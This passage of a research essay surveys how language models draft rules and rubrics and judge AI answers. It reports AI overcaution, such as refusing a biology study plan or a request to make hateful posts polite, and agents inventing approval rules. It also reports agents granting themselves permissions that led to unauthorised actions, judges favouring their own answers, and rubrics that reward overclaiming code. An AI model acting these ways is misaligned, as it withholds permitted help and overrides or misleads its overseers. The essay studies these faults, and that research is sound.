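Refusals explain only part of this, since some outputs were just incomplete. But both variants depend on the first draft, so a single refusal at the start may have eliminated three scenarios.

A loss of 9% spread evenly over all topics would hardly matter in a dataset of this size. This one was not even. Zhang and colleagues report that real biological and chemical risks are underrepresented, because safety measures blocked many of the requests to write about them. If a topic makes up a share s of the planned scenarios, its share of the finished set is

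s × (1 − loss rate for the topic) ÷ (1 − overall loss rate)

In an invented example, 9,000 of the 450,000 planned scenarios (2%) concern dangerous biology or chemistry, and the generators fail to write 6,000 of them. The loss is only 1.3% of the plan, but it removes two thirds of the scenarios on this topic and cuts the topic's share of the finished set to about 0.7%. The 3,000 that survive are probably the mildest. A developer who drafts sub-rules from this set and then tests them on it will get a reassuring score that barely measures how the sub-rules handle the questions where a bad answer could do the most damage.

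Refusals can remove harmless cases along with dangerous ones. When the researchers put the finished questions to 12 models, Claude Opus 4 refused to give a user a study plan for synthetic biology. They attribute the refusal to its constitutional classifier, a separate filter that Anthropic had added mainly to block help with biological weapons. If the same filter blocks scenarios about biology students during drafting, the rulebook will have no sub-rule that allows an assistant to help them.

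The three generators also differed in style and in their most frequent topics, which is partly why the researchers used more than one. Their refusals probably left different gaps in what they wrote, too. As a group, OpenAI's models flatly refused questions about chemical risks more often than questions on other topics, while Claude Opus 4 did the same with questions about biological risks. These refusals occurred when the models were asked to answer questions, and a model may be more or less willing to write a question than to answer it.

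The gaps affect what the study could find, because it looked for problems in published rules by finding questions on which models disagree. Five OpenAI models all fell short of OpenAI's Model Spec on 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. When the researchers read such cases, they often found that the instruction to assume users mean well conflicted with the restrictions on dangerous information. The missing scenarios about biology and chemistry would probably have produced more of these conflicts.

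### Which topics trigger refusals

Refusals can also cluster around groups of people. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to make hateful posts polite while preserving their meaning. Although the purpose was to remove the hate, the models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the posts, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers measured clustering with the ratio

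R = (group's share of refused posts) ÷ (group's share of all posts)

The ratio R was 1.63 for posts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. A developer could calculate the same ratio for the topics of a rulebook if someone kept the list of requests.

The refused posts were generally more toxic than average, so part of the difference between groups may reflect how vicious the posts about each group were. Im and colleagues also counted an answer as a refusal if the model did the rewriting but added a moral lecture, which in a drafting task would be an added restriction. The refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09% when the English posts were translated into Chinese, rewritten by the model in Chinese and translated back. Most of these refusals therefore depended on the language of the request rather than the meaning of the post.

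*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both the rate and the length of refusals varied when only the group in the request changed. One model wrote a joke about heterosexuals but refused to write one about lesbians. If a model like this drafted examples of acceptable teasing, it might produce plenty for some groups and none for others, and the developer would have to guess whether the omission was deliberate.

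### Softened cases

In the stress-testing study, the first drafts of the requests were often fairly neutral. One user asked for the assistant's favourite piece of music, which an assistant could decline to answer without annoying anyone. The researchers added the biased variants to make the questions harder. One request in the finished set is for a thrilling story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson. Another is from someone about to address a company's board, who wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

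The mild first drafts may have come from the prompt rather than from safety tuning. The prompt called for a question that required the assistant to balance two values, which encourages moderation. The same models wrote much more pointed versions when told to, so a plain instruction can undo the softening, at least on everyday subjects.

The instruction may not be enough on dangerous subjects. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagSafe, a safety benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent. Models wrote its test requests and rubrics. For the harder half, a model had to rewrite existing harmful requests as more complicated tasks while keeping the harmful aim. A second model checked each draft and returned failures with reasons, for up to three rounds.

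| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Started | 1,811 |
| Skipped because a model refused or its output was unreadable | 74 |
| Accepted in the first round | 991 |
| Accepted in the second round | 474 |
| Accepted in the third round | 101 |
| Never accepted | 171 |

At most 4% of the requests ended in a refusal, but 43% of the remaining drafts failed the first check. The checker could also reject a draft for clumsy wording or constraints that did not fit, so the softening of requests explains only some of these failures, though it was a familiar problem. In one example from Li and colleagues, the original request was for a list of substances, but the first draft asked only for the headline of an article about them. The researchers had explicitly told the drafting model not to do this. Without the checker, the headline request would have entered the benchmark as a test of dangerous requests, and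 nearly every model would have passed it.

### Drafting with a model trained only to be helpful

Anthropic avoided some of these problems in Constitutional AI by starting with a model that it had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. If the first answer to a harmful request is "I can't help with that", there is little to critique, and the revision is likely to be another refusal. A model trained on many such examples would learn to refuse without learning why. Starting from a helpful-only model also means the limits come from the constitution and not from earlier safety tuning, whose rules may have been different.

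A helpful-only drafting model would presumably write the scenario about the neighbour's dog, with less reason to soften it. But it would still have defaults from pretraining and from its raters, so it might add warnings to sub-rules. It might also draft too few limits, because nobody had trained it to look for them. Developers outside the company that made a model usually cannot get a helpful-only version.

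Some researchers have instead altered models to stop them refusing. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, changed the internal signals of Llama 3 and Qwen models so that they would rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, then used the results to train other models to clean up toxic text. Those models performed up to 30% worse than models trained on human-written sentences, mainly because the altered models repeated a small set of insults. A drafter altered this way might likewise write a thousand threatening scenarios that are nearly all the same. The narrow vocabulary may be left over from the safety tuning the models had before they were altered, so a model that never had such tuning might do better.

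An uncensored model may still soften some of its output. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used uncensored models to reword 200 posts from the forum 4chan that OpenAI's moderation tool had classed as harmful. The tool still classed 184 of the reworded posts as harmful. The other 16 are weak evidence of softening, because some of the original posts must have been just over the tool's threshold, and any rewording could have moved those below it.

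### Added warnings and restrictions

An unnecessary restriction is harder to detect than a refusal because a sub-rule to consult a professional looks like careful work. To count such additions, researchers need a record of what the model had grounds to write. Chu (2026) had such a record in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, but for summaries rather than rulebooks.

Chu studied AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. When an agent's history becomes too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. Each artificial task listed which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. A program flagged suspicious summaries, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 read the flagged ones to check whether the agent had written a restriction or permission that had no basis in the task.

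| Model | Summaries | With an unsupported restriction | With an unsupported permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

Unsupported restrictions were between two and three times as common overall. In a typical example from an earlier set of tasks, the agent noted that it must request approval before publishing a draft on an internal wiki, when no approval was needed. The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only what the program had flagged and applied a strict standard. When Chu labelled 60 items by hand, 12 that the AI readers had not confirmed seemed to qualify.

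The cause may have been one vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." In 46 of the 64 unsupported restrictions from the earlier set, the agent's reasoning had already connected approval with the action, often as a guess. Chu replaced the sentence with one stating that approval was needed only where the rules or the user's request required it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while requests for necessary approvals stayed almost the same (2,205 and 2,199 out of 3,840 runs). Chu points out that this shows the new sentence prevents most of the restrictions but doesn't show that the old one caused them.

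A short principle is vague in a similar way, and a drafting model, unlike an agent summarising its own work, is supposed to add things. The rates for rulebooks could therefore be much higher, and the study provides no way to estimate them. It is also unclear whether the extra restrictions made the agents more cautious. In the main test, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the restrictions and in 119 of 148 when neutral filler replaced them, a difference that could easily be chance. False permissions were rarer but may have done more harm. Removing them reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs, though Chu planned this analysis after seeing the data.

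Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write rules for robots, including "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision". The procedure encouraged such rules whatever the model's safety tuning, because it began with photographs of ordinary rooms, had a model add a hazard, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and then asked for rules to prevent accidents. The researchers note that a hospital might want the rule about door handles.

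The best generated constitutions were not too restrictive overall. The researchers tested them by having Gemini judge whether instructions in situations based on real injuries were undesirable. Its verdicts matched human labels 89.7% of the time with no constitution, 87.6% with Asimov's Three Laws, and 94.7% with the best generated constitution. Rules that forbade too much would have lowered the score by causing wrong verdicts on harmless instructions. However, this part of the test had only 163 human labels, so the five-point gain over no constitution amounts to about eight answers. On the full benchmark, one generated constitution of 32 rules scored 79.1%, below the 83.6% Gemini scored without a constitution.

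Different source material can also produce more permissive rules. In *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a model generated rules from science fiction. One rule, drawn from *R.U.R.*, a play about a robot uprising, allows violence against humans in immediate self-defence. An automatic merging step later discarded 579 candidate rules with ethical problems and produced a constitution of 128 rules, so the final document is milder than the first drafts. Other researchers have found that model-written rubrics leave out safety limits that people include. Safety tuning therefore does not make every draft more restrictive, and the task and source material can matter more.

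### When a judge supplies the disclaimer

A judge model can add a restriction to a rule that someone else wrote. In the stress-testing study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether 5,000 responses complied with the Model Spec. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which indicates moderate agreement. Claude found a problem with 48.1% of the responses, Gemini with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules rather than carelessness.

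Claude accepted a response that used a simplified example to explain how a bank might assess loan applications. o3 marked it as a violation because it took the Model Spec's section on regulated advice to require a statement that the assistant was not a licensed financial professional. In another case, a parent had asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. Claude objected to the response for leaving them out, but o3 did not. So a developer can't simply choose the most lenient judge, or assume that a model that adds few restrictions on one subject will add few on another. If the models drafted as they judged, o3 would put more disclaimers into sub-rules about money, and Claude would write stricter sub-rules about teaching science.

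### Safety rubrics with built-in exemptions

Li and colleagues tried to prevent excessive restriction when they had a model write the rubrics for DiagSafe. They collected 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in places including the European Union, the United States and China. A model merged these into 84 kinds of harm and specified what to forbid and what to allow for each. Experts then revised the specifications. Tencent's Hy3 model wrote a separate rubric for every test request, and a model then checked and repaired each rubric.

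Each rubric had to include four to six specific harms, with at least two exemptions for each. An exemption is something a judge must not count as unsafe, such as general education about a risk. For example, the rubric for a question about suicide has an item on encouraging suicide, and a response does not fail it merely because it lacks empathy, warnings or details of crisis services. Many people would want an assistant to include these, but omitting them is a different fault from encouraging suicide. The rubrics score usefulness separately, and a bare refusal gets one point out of three.

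Experts approved 251 of the 252 rubrics they reviewed. They rejected a rubric if it missed a relevant harm, contradicted the specification or included a redundant criterion. The rubrics also helped judge models agree with people. On 236 responses that three experts had labelled, Hy3 agreed with the majority label 87.3% of the time with a generic instruction and 95.3% with the rubrics. Hy3 had written the rubrics itself, which may have helped, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro also improved, from 80.5% to 89.4%.

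These results show that a model can write usable safety criteria when its instructions require exemptions, but not how many restrictions the exemptions prevented. Li and colleagues did not test rubrics without exemptions, and the review had no human-written rubrics for comparison. The experts also worked from the same specifications as Hy3, so if the specification for adult products is too strict, the rubrics, judge models and human labels will all be too strict and will still agree closely.

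## How model-written rubrics differ from human-written ones

The experts who reviewed DiagSafe's rubrics had no human-written ones to compare them with, but such rubrics exist for many other requests. For HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 health conversations. Researchers can ask a model to write a rubric for one of these conversations and compare it with the physicians' rubric. The physicians' rubric serves as the human reference H, which most of the studies of values and refusals lacked, so researchers can estimate the shared skew b.

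They can compare the criteria themselves:

missed = (expert criteria with no similar model criterion) ÷ (all expert criteria)

unmatched = (model criteria with no similar expert criterion) ÷ (all model criteria)

If every item has equal weight, the missed share is one minus the representation measure used for the man thinking of proposing. Researchers can also score the same answers with both rubrics and check whether the results agree. This avoids having to decide whether two criteria mean the same thing, but the result depends on the judge model and on which answers it scores.

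### Replacing the model's rubric with a human one

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 requests, each with two answers, one of which people had preferred. Most requests were for general chat, coding or science. The researchers took the pairs from existing datasets and kept only hard ones. In some, the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least one and a half times as long as the other. In others, judge models had made several reasoning errors when comparing the answers. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

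Seven models then chose the better answer in each pair under three conditions. The table shows how often they agreed with the human preference.

| Model | No rubric | Rubric the model wrote | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
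| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and some models did worse because the researchers had chosen pairs in which the bad answer looks good. The models usually did a little better when they wrote a rubric first. Giving them the human-written rubric instead added another 22 to 28 points.

Apart from GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the seven, the models were within 6 points of one another in accuracy with their own rubrics and within 3 points with the human ones. A large shared skew and small model-specific skews would produce this pattern. The pattern matches the formula only loosely, because accuracy doesn't directly measure what is in a rubric, and two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes.

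Sampling more rubrics from the same model did not improve accuracy, as we would expect if the problem is b rather than run-to-run variation. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per request.

The researchers kept some of these pairs because models had reasoned badly about them, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary requests. The human rubrics had two authors and a reviewer, while each model worked alone. Some of the human rubrics' advantage may come from the extra checking, although letting the models revise their own rubrics changed almost nothing.

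### Too many demands and too few refusals

Zhang and colleagues also compared 574 human criteria with 732 model-written ones. Of the model-written criteria, 17.9% had the lowest necessity rating, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. In the formula, this 7.8-point difference is b and d together. The models also wrote more criteria with the highest rigidity rating (12.8% against 7.7%). Human annotators tended to be stricter about what the request needed (the two ratings correlated at 0.31), while the models' strictness had little to do with necessity (0.13).

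When the criteria were matched one by one, five methods of prompting a model for a rubric recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human list. That share is high partly because most human lists had only four to six items. A model's list of 15 that covered five human items once each would still leave ten unmatched, or 67%. The missed human criteria are harder to explain this way, since a longer list should make it easier to cover a short one.

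Model-written rubrics required too little on safety. About 80 of the pairs tested whether a judge would prefer the safer answer. Accuracy on these pairs was 25% to 39% with model-written rubrics, depending on the model and method, and 89% to 95% with human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues explain that the human rubrics specified when an assistant should refuse, and the model-written ones rarely did.

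### A complete-looking answer to an impossible task

One user in RubricBench wanted Java code that would translate any database query from SQL, a common query language, into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The code was "to handle all the cases". The two rubrics called for different things:

| Human rubric | Model-written rubric |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge that handling all cases is unrealistic. | Handle all cases. |
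| State which queries the code supports and which it excludes. | Use a particular library, such as JSqlParser. |
| Write the code for the supported queries. | Follow a particular design, such as the Visitor pattern. |

Answer A was a partial converter that claimed to handle everything. Answer B explained that converting everything was not feasible and proposed code for a stated subset of queries. Under the human rubric, B won because it was honest about its scope and A was misleading. Under the model's rubric, A passed the checklist and B failed for being incomplete, so the judge chose A. Training an assistant on such verdicts would teach it to claim more than its code can do.

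The user hadn't asked for the library or the design pattern. The model presumably added them because good code for this task often uses them, much as it might add informed consent to a rule about choices. The judge's scoring may have contributed too, since Answer A matched text patterns and so arguably should have failed a criterion that required a parsing library.

In another example, a user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The model's rubric graded the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked for the rate. The human rubric required the assistant to ask and ruled out any calculation from a guessed rate. This example is more debatable, because many people would like an answer such as "at 3% it would be this much, but tell me your rate", which the human rubric would mark down.

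### What physicians included and a model left out

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared physicians' criteria from HealthBench with rubrics by Qwen3-14B, a small model. The model worked *zero-shot*, meaning it was given instructions but no example rubrics. It missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. These figures depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. Halving that threshold reduced the unmatched share to 9%.

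In one example, a woman writes that she is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, and asks what to do if there are complications. The model wrote ten sensible but general criteria, such as recommending transfer to a hospital, listing warning signs and explaining how to arrange transport. The physicians wrote 14, which included telling her to work with the staff at the post, who could stabilise her while she waited, and to consider private transport if no ambulance was available. They also took off ten points for recommending manoeuvres she could not perform on herself. The model's criteria evidently took into account that the post was poorly equipped, but not who would be in the room and what each of them could do.

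The model also made a mistake with the points. A rubric of this kind awards positive points for good behaviour and negative points for bad behaviour, and a judge adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets. Five of the model's criteria described good behaviour but carried negative points, such as −5 for "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". If an answer met all ten criteria, it would score

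(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3) − (5 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2) = 17 − 17 = 0

An answer that met the five positive criteria and also gave the dangerous advice would score 17. This confusion may help explain why physician-written answers to 300 questions averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians' own rubrics. A larger model would probably make the mistake less often, but a developer should check the signs before training on such a rubric.

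The physicians' rubric also has flaws. Two of its criteria seem to conflict, as one awards seven points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour and another deducts ten for advising "light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions". Expert rubrics are a useful reference, but some of the difference between a model's rubric and an expert's comes from flaws in the expert's.

Dhole and Agichtein found that showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions brought its criteria closer to theirs. In RubricBench, the prompting method that recovered the most human criteria started from general criteria chosen by people.

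### How far seven models differ

To separate model-specific skew from shared skew, researchers need several models to write rubrics for the same requests. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven general-purpose models write rubrics for 700 health, finance, law and research requests that already had expert-written rubrics. Eight models, some of them among the seven, had answered every request. A judge model scored the eight answers with each rubric, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the ranking under the expert's rubric.

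Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, averaged over the requests. For eight answers without ties,

ρ = 1 − Σd² ÷ 84

where d is the difference between an answer's place in one order and its place in the other. Identical orders give 1.

| Drafting model | Rank correlation with expert rubrics | Average rubric length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.434 | 647 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.406 | 511 |
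| Kimi K2.5 | 0.367 | 348 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.310 | 303 |
| GLM-5 | 0.309 | 228 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.289 | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.275 | 299 |

The seven correlations differ by at most 0.16, and all are well below 1. A rubric written by GPT-5.2 places a typical answer about 2.4 places away from where the expert rubric puts it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 the distance is about 2.8 places, and with a random order it would be about 3.2. The choice of drafting model therefore matters, but it changes the distance from the expert ranking by less than the distance that remains with any of the seven.

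That shared distance is not all skew, because two experts would not produce identical orders either. Chen and colleagues had only one expert rubric per request, so we don't know whether a second physician or lawyer would score 0.5 or 0.9 on this measure. If a second expert would score 0.5, GPT-5.2 is nearly as close to the first expert as the second would be.

Some of the differences between models may reflect rubric length. The four models with the longest rubrics also have the four highest correlations, in the same order. A short rubric can give several answers the same score, which leaves them unranked. Ties would also explain why DeepSeek-V3.2's rubrics put an answer that was best by the expert rubric in first place only 6% of the time, when random choice would do so at least 12.5% of the time. If length is part of the cause, a developer could reduce the model-specific skew by asking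 every model for more criteria. Length doesn't explain everything, though, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote longer rubrics than GLM-5 and did worse.

The rubrics were poor at distinguishing good answers from very good ones. When Chen and colleagues kept only the three answers to each request with the highest expert-rubric scores, the correlations fell to between 0.04 and 0.17. Model-written rubrics therefore seem to match expert judgment mainly in identifying bad answers.

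Chen and colleagues also cite *Learning to Judge: LLMs Designing and Applying Evaluation Rubrics*, by Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), as evidence that model-written criteria align poorly with human ones on factual subjects. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), summarises the same work as finding that rubrics are consistent within a model and fragmented across models. That sounds like a small e and a large d, which would differ from RubricBench's results. But the summary could refer to either the criteria or the scores they produce, and two rubrics with no criterion in common may still rank eight answers in the same order. The survey's wording is therefore weak evidence about how much the choice of drafting model matters.

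### Improving an answer by the model's criteria

Newer models have not closed the gap. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, took 105 HealthBench questions and had Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B write a rubric for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions, then edited each answer as little as possible so that it met every criterion in a model's rubric. The researchers measured how far the edit also improved the answer by the physicians' criteria:

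transfer = (expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before it) ÷ (expert criteria not met before it)

Transfer was 11% with Opus 5's rubrics and not reliably different from zero with the other two models' rubrics. Editing an answer to meet the physicians' criteria also did little to raise its score on the models' rubrics. An assistant trained on any of the models' rubrics might therefore improve steadily by the drafting model's standard while a physician saw hardly any change.

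Edits that made answers worse had much larger effects. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited an answer to fail every criterion in a model's rubric, the answer also stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the expert criteria it had met before. This is not very surprising, because an answer that fails ten reasonable criteria at once is likely to be terrible by any standard. But it fits the finding about the three best answers. Models and physicians apparently agree on the basics, which a good answer already covers, and differ on what would make it better. The pattern also held for most of the other models that wrote answers, though not for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

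Skalnes and colleagues found few reliable differences among the three drafting models when they used older measures, such as matching criteria and correlating scores, but their own test did find differences. Opus 5's rubrics were better than Qwen3.8-27B's as a target for improvement, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's were best at detecting a spoiled answer. The size of a model-specific skew therefore depends partly on what the developer wants the rubric for.

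### When the model that wrote the criteria also scores

A developer may use one model to write a rubric, answer the requests and score the answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied the last step. They had 12 models score answers from all 12, including their own, one criterion at a time. Their measure is

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes)

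A ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient with itself. For programming problems, the criteria were tests that a computer could run, so the researchers knew the right verdicts. GPT-5's ratio was 20. It was right about 97% of the tests, so the ratio compares two rare kinds of error. GPT-5 was also good at programming, which may make its mistakes harder to spot. When the researchers grouped answers by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was lower but still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-5 made no such errors in the easiest group.

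Health answers can't be judged with that certainty, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different developers as the reference. After adjusting for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own HealthBench answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than the panel did. Six of the 12 judges were clearly more lenient with their own answers, four were clearly harsher, and two showed no clear difference. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

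People or programs supplied all the criteria in this study, so it does not show what happens when a judge scores with criteria it wrote itself. A model's answers could gain both from the model's criteria and from its scoring. In an invented example, a model's answers score 60 under an expert's rubric with an independent judge. They score 68 under the model's own rubric, because it lists things the model tends to include anyway, and 72 when the model also does the scoring. A different judge would remove the last 4 points but not the 8 that come from the criteria. In GenRubric's comparison, the three models with the highest correlations had each written one of the eight answers. Criteria that suited their own answers would have raised their correlations if those answers were also good by the experts' standard. This cannot fully explain the ranking, since DeepSeek-V3.2 had also written one of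 the answers and came last.

The criteria may also have little effect on a judge's verdicts, whoever wrote them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of 1,000 HealthBench criteria and left the answers unchanged. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so for only 17% of the criteria with one model's answers and 32% with another's. The criteria clearly did affect the judges in RubricBench, since replacing a rubric changed so many of their choices. With a judge like Qwen2.5-7B, however, a developer could replace a biased rubric with a better one and see much the same scores.

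### Quality and contested values

Most of these rubrics concern the quality of an answer. Physicians have real authority on whether a rural health post should arrange a transfer, so when a model's criteria differ from theirs, that is a fairly good sign that the model's are faulty. Nobody has similar authority over how much an assistant should respect a risky choice. A developer cannot use a 26-point gap on coding and science questions to estimate how far a model's criteria for respecting choices would be from those of the people who endorsed the principle.

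The usual way of building a human reference rubric also tends to remove disagreement about values. In RubricBench, the senior reviewer kept only criteria on which the annotators agreed and dropped subjective ones. That makes sense for a request about databases, but for a principle like "respect people's choices", the criteria that one annotator wrote and the other rejected would be the most informative part of the comparison.

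Contested values sometimes appear in these rubrics. After seeing physicians' rubrics for similar questions, Qwen3-14B wrote a new one for the woman in labour. One criterion awards ten points for telling her that complications require rapid transfer "even if the user prefers to stay at the rural post". She had expressed no such preference, and none of the physicians' 14 criteria mentions one. The medical advice may well be right, but how an assistant should respond if she wants to stay is the kind of question that a principle about choices leaves open, and the drafting model both introduced it and answered it.

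## Whether different models write different rulebooks

A different drafting model might not have written a criterion about overriding the wishes of the woman in labour. Qwen3-14B might also have left it out on a second attempt. An experiment to find out how much the choice of model matters would have four steps:

1. Give several drafting models the same principles and the same prompt.
2. Have each model draft the rulebook many times, to see how much its own drafts vary.
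3. Compare the texts.
4. Have one fixed model apply every rulebook to the same cases, and compare the decisions.

No published study appears to have taken all four steps. The nearest is *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), in which agents built on six families of models wrote constitutions. The families differed in how they divided clauses among subjects. The constitutions gave humans little attention, and most of it came from two of the models. But these differences concern which subjects a constitution should cover, and a developer who gives the drafting model the 75 public principles has largely settled that. The prompts and tasks also played an important role in the final text, according to the paper.

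Other researchers have compared decisions made under different rulebooks, but not the models that draft the rulebooks. Sermanet and colleagues had one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, apply 339 robot constitutions. Some were written by people, some by a model, and some by a model that then amended its own draft. The text clearly affected Gemini's decisions, since its agreement with human labels fell to about 50% under a constitution called "No Rules". *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) uses a similar design for content moderation. One model searches the web and drafts a moderation policy, and a fixed second model uses the policy to classify posts. The second model was more accurate with the drafted policies than with a bare definition of the forbidden content, and in several domains the drafted policies did about as well as policy sections written by experts. Researchers could use either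 design to compare drafters by changing only the drafting model.

### Two lists of principles from the same choices

The most detailed evidence comes from a task that runs in the opposite direction, from decisions to principles. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues start from datasets in which people chose the better of two answers. They then ask whether a language model can write principles that explain the choices. They divide the work into three roles:

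- The *discoverer* is a model that reads pairs of answers, with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles.
- The *annotator* is a model that applies each principle to each pair. It votes for answer A, for answer B or for "not applicable".
- The *executor* makes the final choice. It can be a model that reads the whole list of principles, or a simple procedure such as counting the annotator's votes.

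The discoverer's job resembles that of a drafting model, and the other two roles together resemble a judge model. Clifford and colleagues separated the roles because a list of principles does not include instructions for combining them. If one principle favours detail and another favours brevity, the executor has to decide between them.

In one experiment, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each derived principles from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that often touch on social and ethical questions. For each model, a program picked the 30 principles that together best predicted the choices in the training data. DeepSeek's list includes principles for choosing the response that "expresses understanding of the user's concern" or "focuses on interpersonal relationships context". GPT-4o-mini's list includes principles for choosing the response that "invites further elaboration on topics" or "includes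 practical cashflow management advice". Despite these differences, the lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of the choices, respectively, in 400 comparisons that the models had not seen.

This shows that two quite different lists can fit the same data equally well. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini have different values. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair of lists because their accuracies matched, and they did not report what happens when one model derives its principles twice. A second run of DeepSeek might have produced a list that differed from its first as much as GPT-4o-mini's did. Many of the principles, such as GPT-4o-mini's advice to avoid "mentioning previous recipe failures", are so narrow that they seem to come from single conversations. At least half of the principles in each list applied to fewer than 8% of the comparisons. With principles this narrow, the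 contents of a list depend heavily on which conversations the model read.

Equal accuracy also says little about whether the lists lead to the same decisions. There are only two answers to choose from, so the lists disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and both are above 50%, then

|a₁ − a₂| ≤ share of comparisons with different decisions ≤ 2 − a₁ − a₂

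The two lists, with accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0%, could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 68.3% of the comparisons. A developer who looked only at the accuracies couldn't tell whether the lists were interchangeable in practice or contradicted each other most of the time.

Whether the lists matched in accuracy also depended on the executor. The table gives each list's accuracy on the unseen PRISM comparisons under four executors.

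| Executor | DeepSeek's principles | GPT-4o-mini's principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that reads the list | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Majority vote of the applicable principles | 65.2% | 60.8% |
| The most accurate applicable principle decides | 61.0% | 57.8% |
| A decision tree trained on the votes | 64.0% | 52.2% |

With a language model as executor, GPT-4o-mini's list looks as good as DeepSeek's. With the other three executors, it does worse, and with the decision tree it does little better than chance. A capable executor can therefore hide a real difference between two rulebooks, probably because it makes up for a weak list with its own sense of which answer is better. Clifford and colleagues similarly suggest that language-model executors in general can ignore unhelpful principles and add missing criteria. GPT-4o-mini's votes as annotator may also partly explain its weaker results,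 since each model annotated with its own principles.

### Six models applying the same principles

Clifford and colleagues also kept the principles fixed and changed the annotator. They sampled ten principles from each of six discoverers and had all six models vote on them. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied, compared with 87.0% when the same model repeated the task. Where both models thought a principle applied, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time (73.0% for a refined set of principles), compared with 80.5% when one model repeated the task.

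The 80.5% deserves as much attention as the gap. A model that votes differently on a fifth of the cases when it simply tries again is a noisy instrument. Different models disagreed on 27.8% of votes and repeated runs of the same model on 19.5%, so repetition alone produces about 70% as much disagreement as a change of model. Clifford and colleagues describe the rest as genuine differences in how models interpret the text. That seems right on average, but the average hides a good deal of variation between pairs:

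| Annotators | Same vote |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 73.9% |
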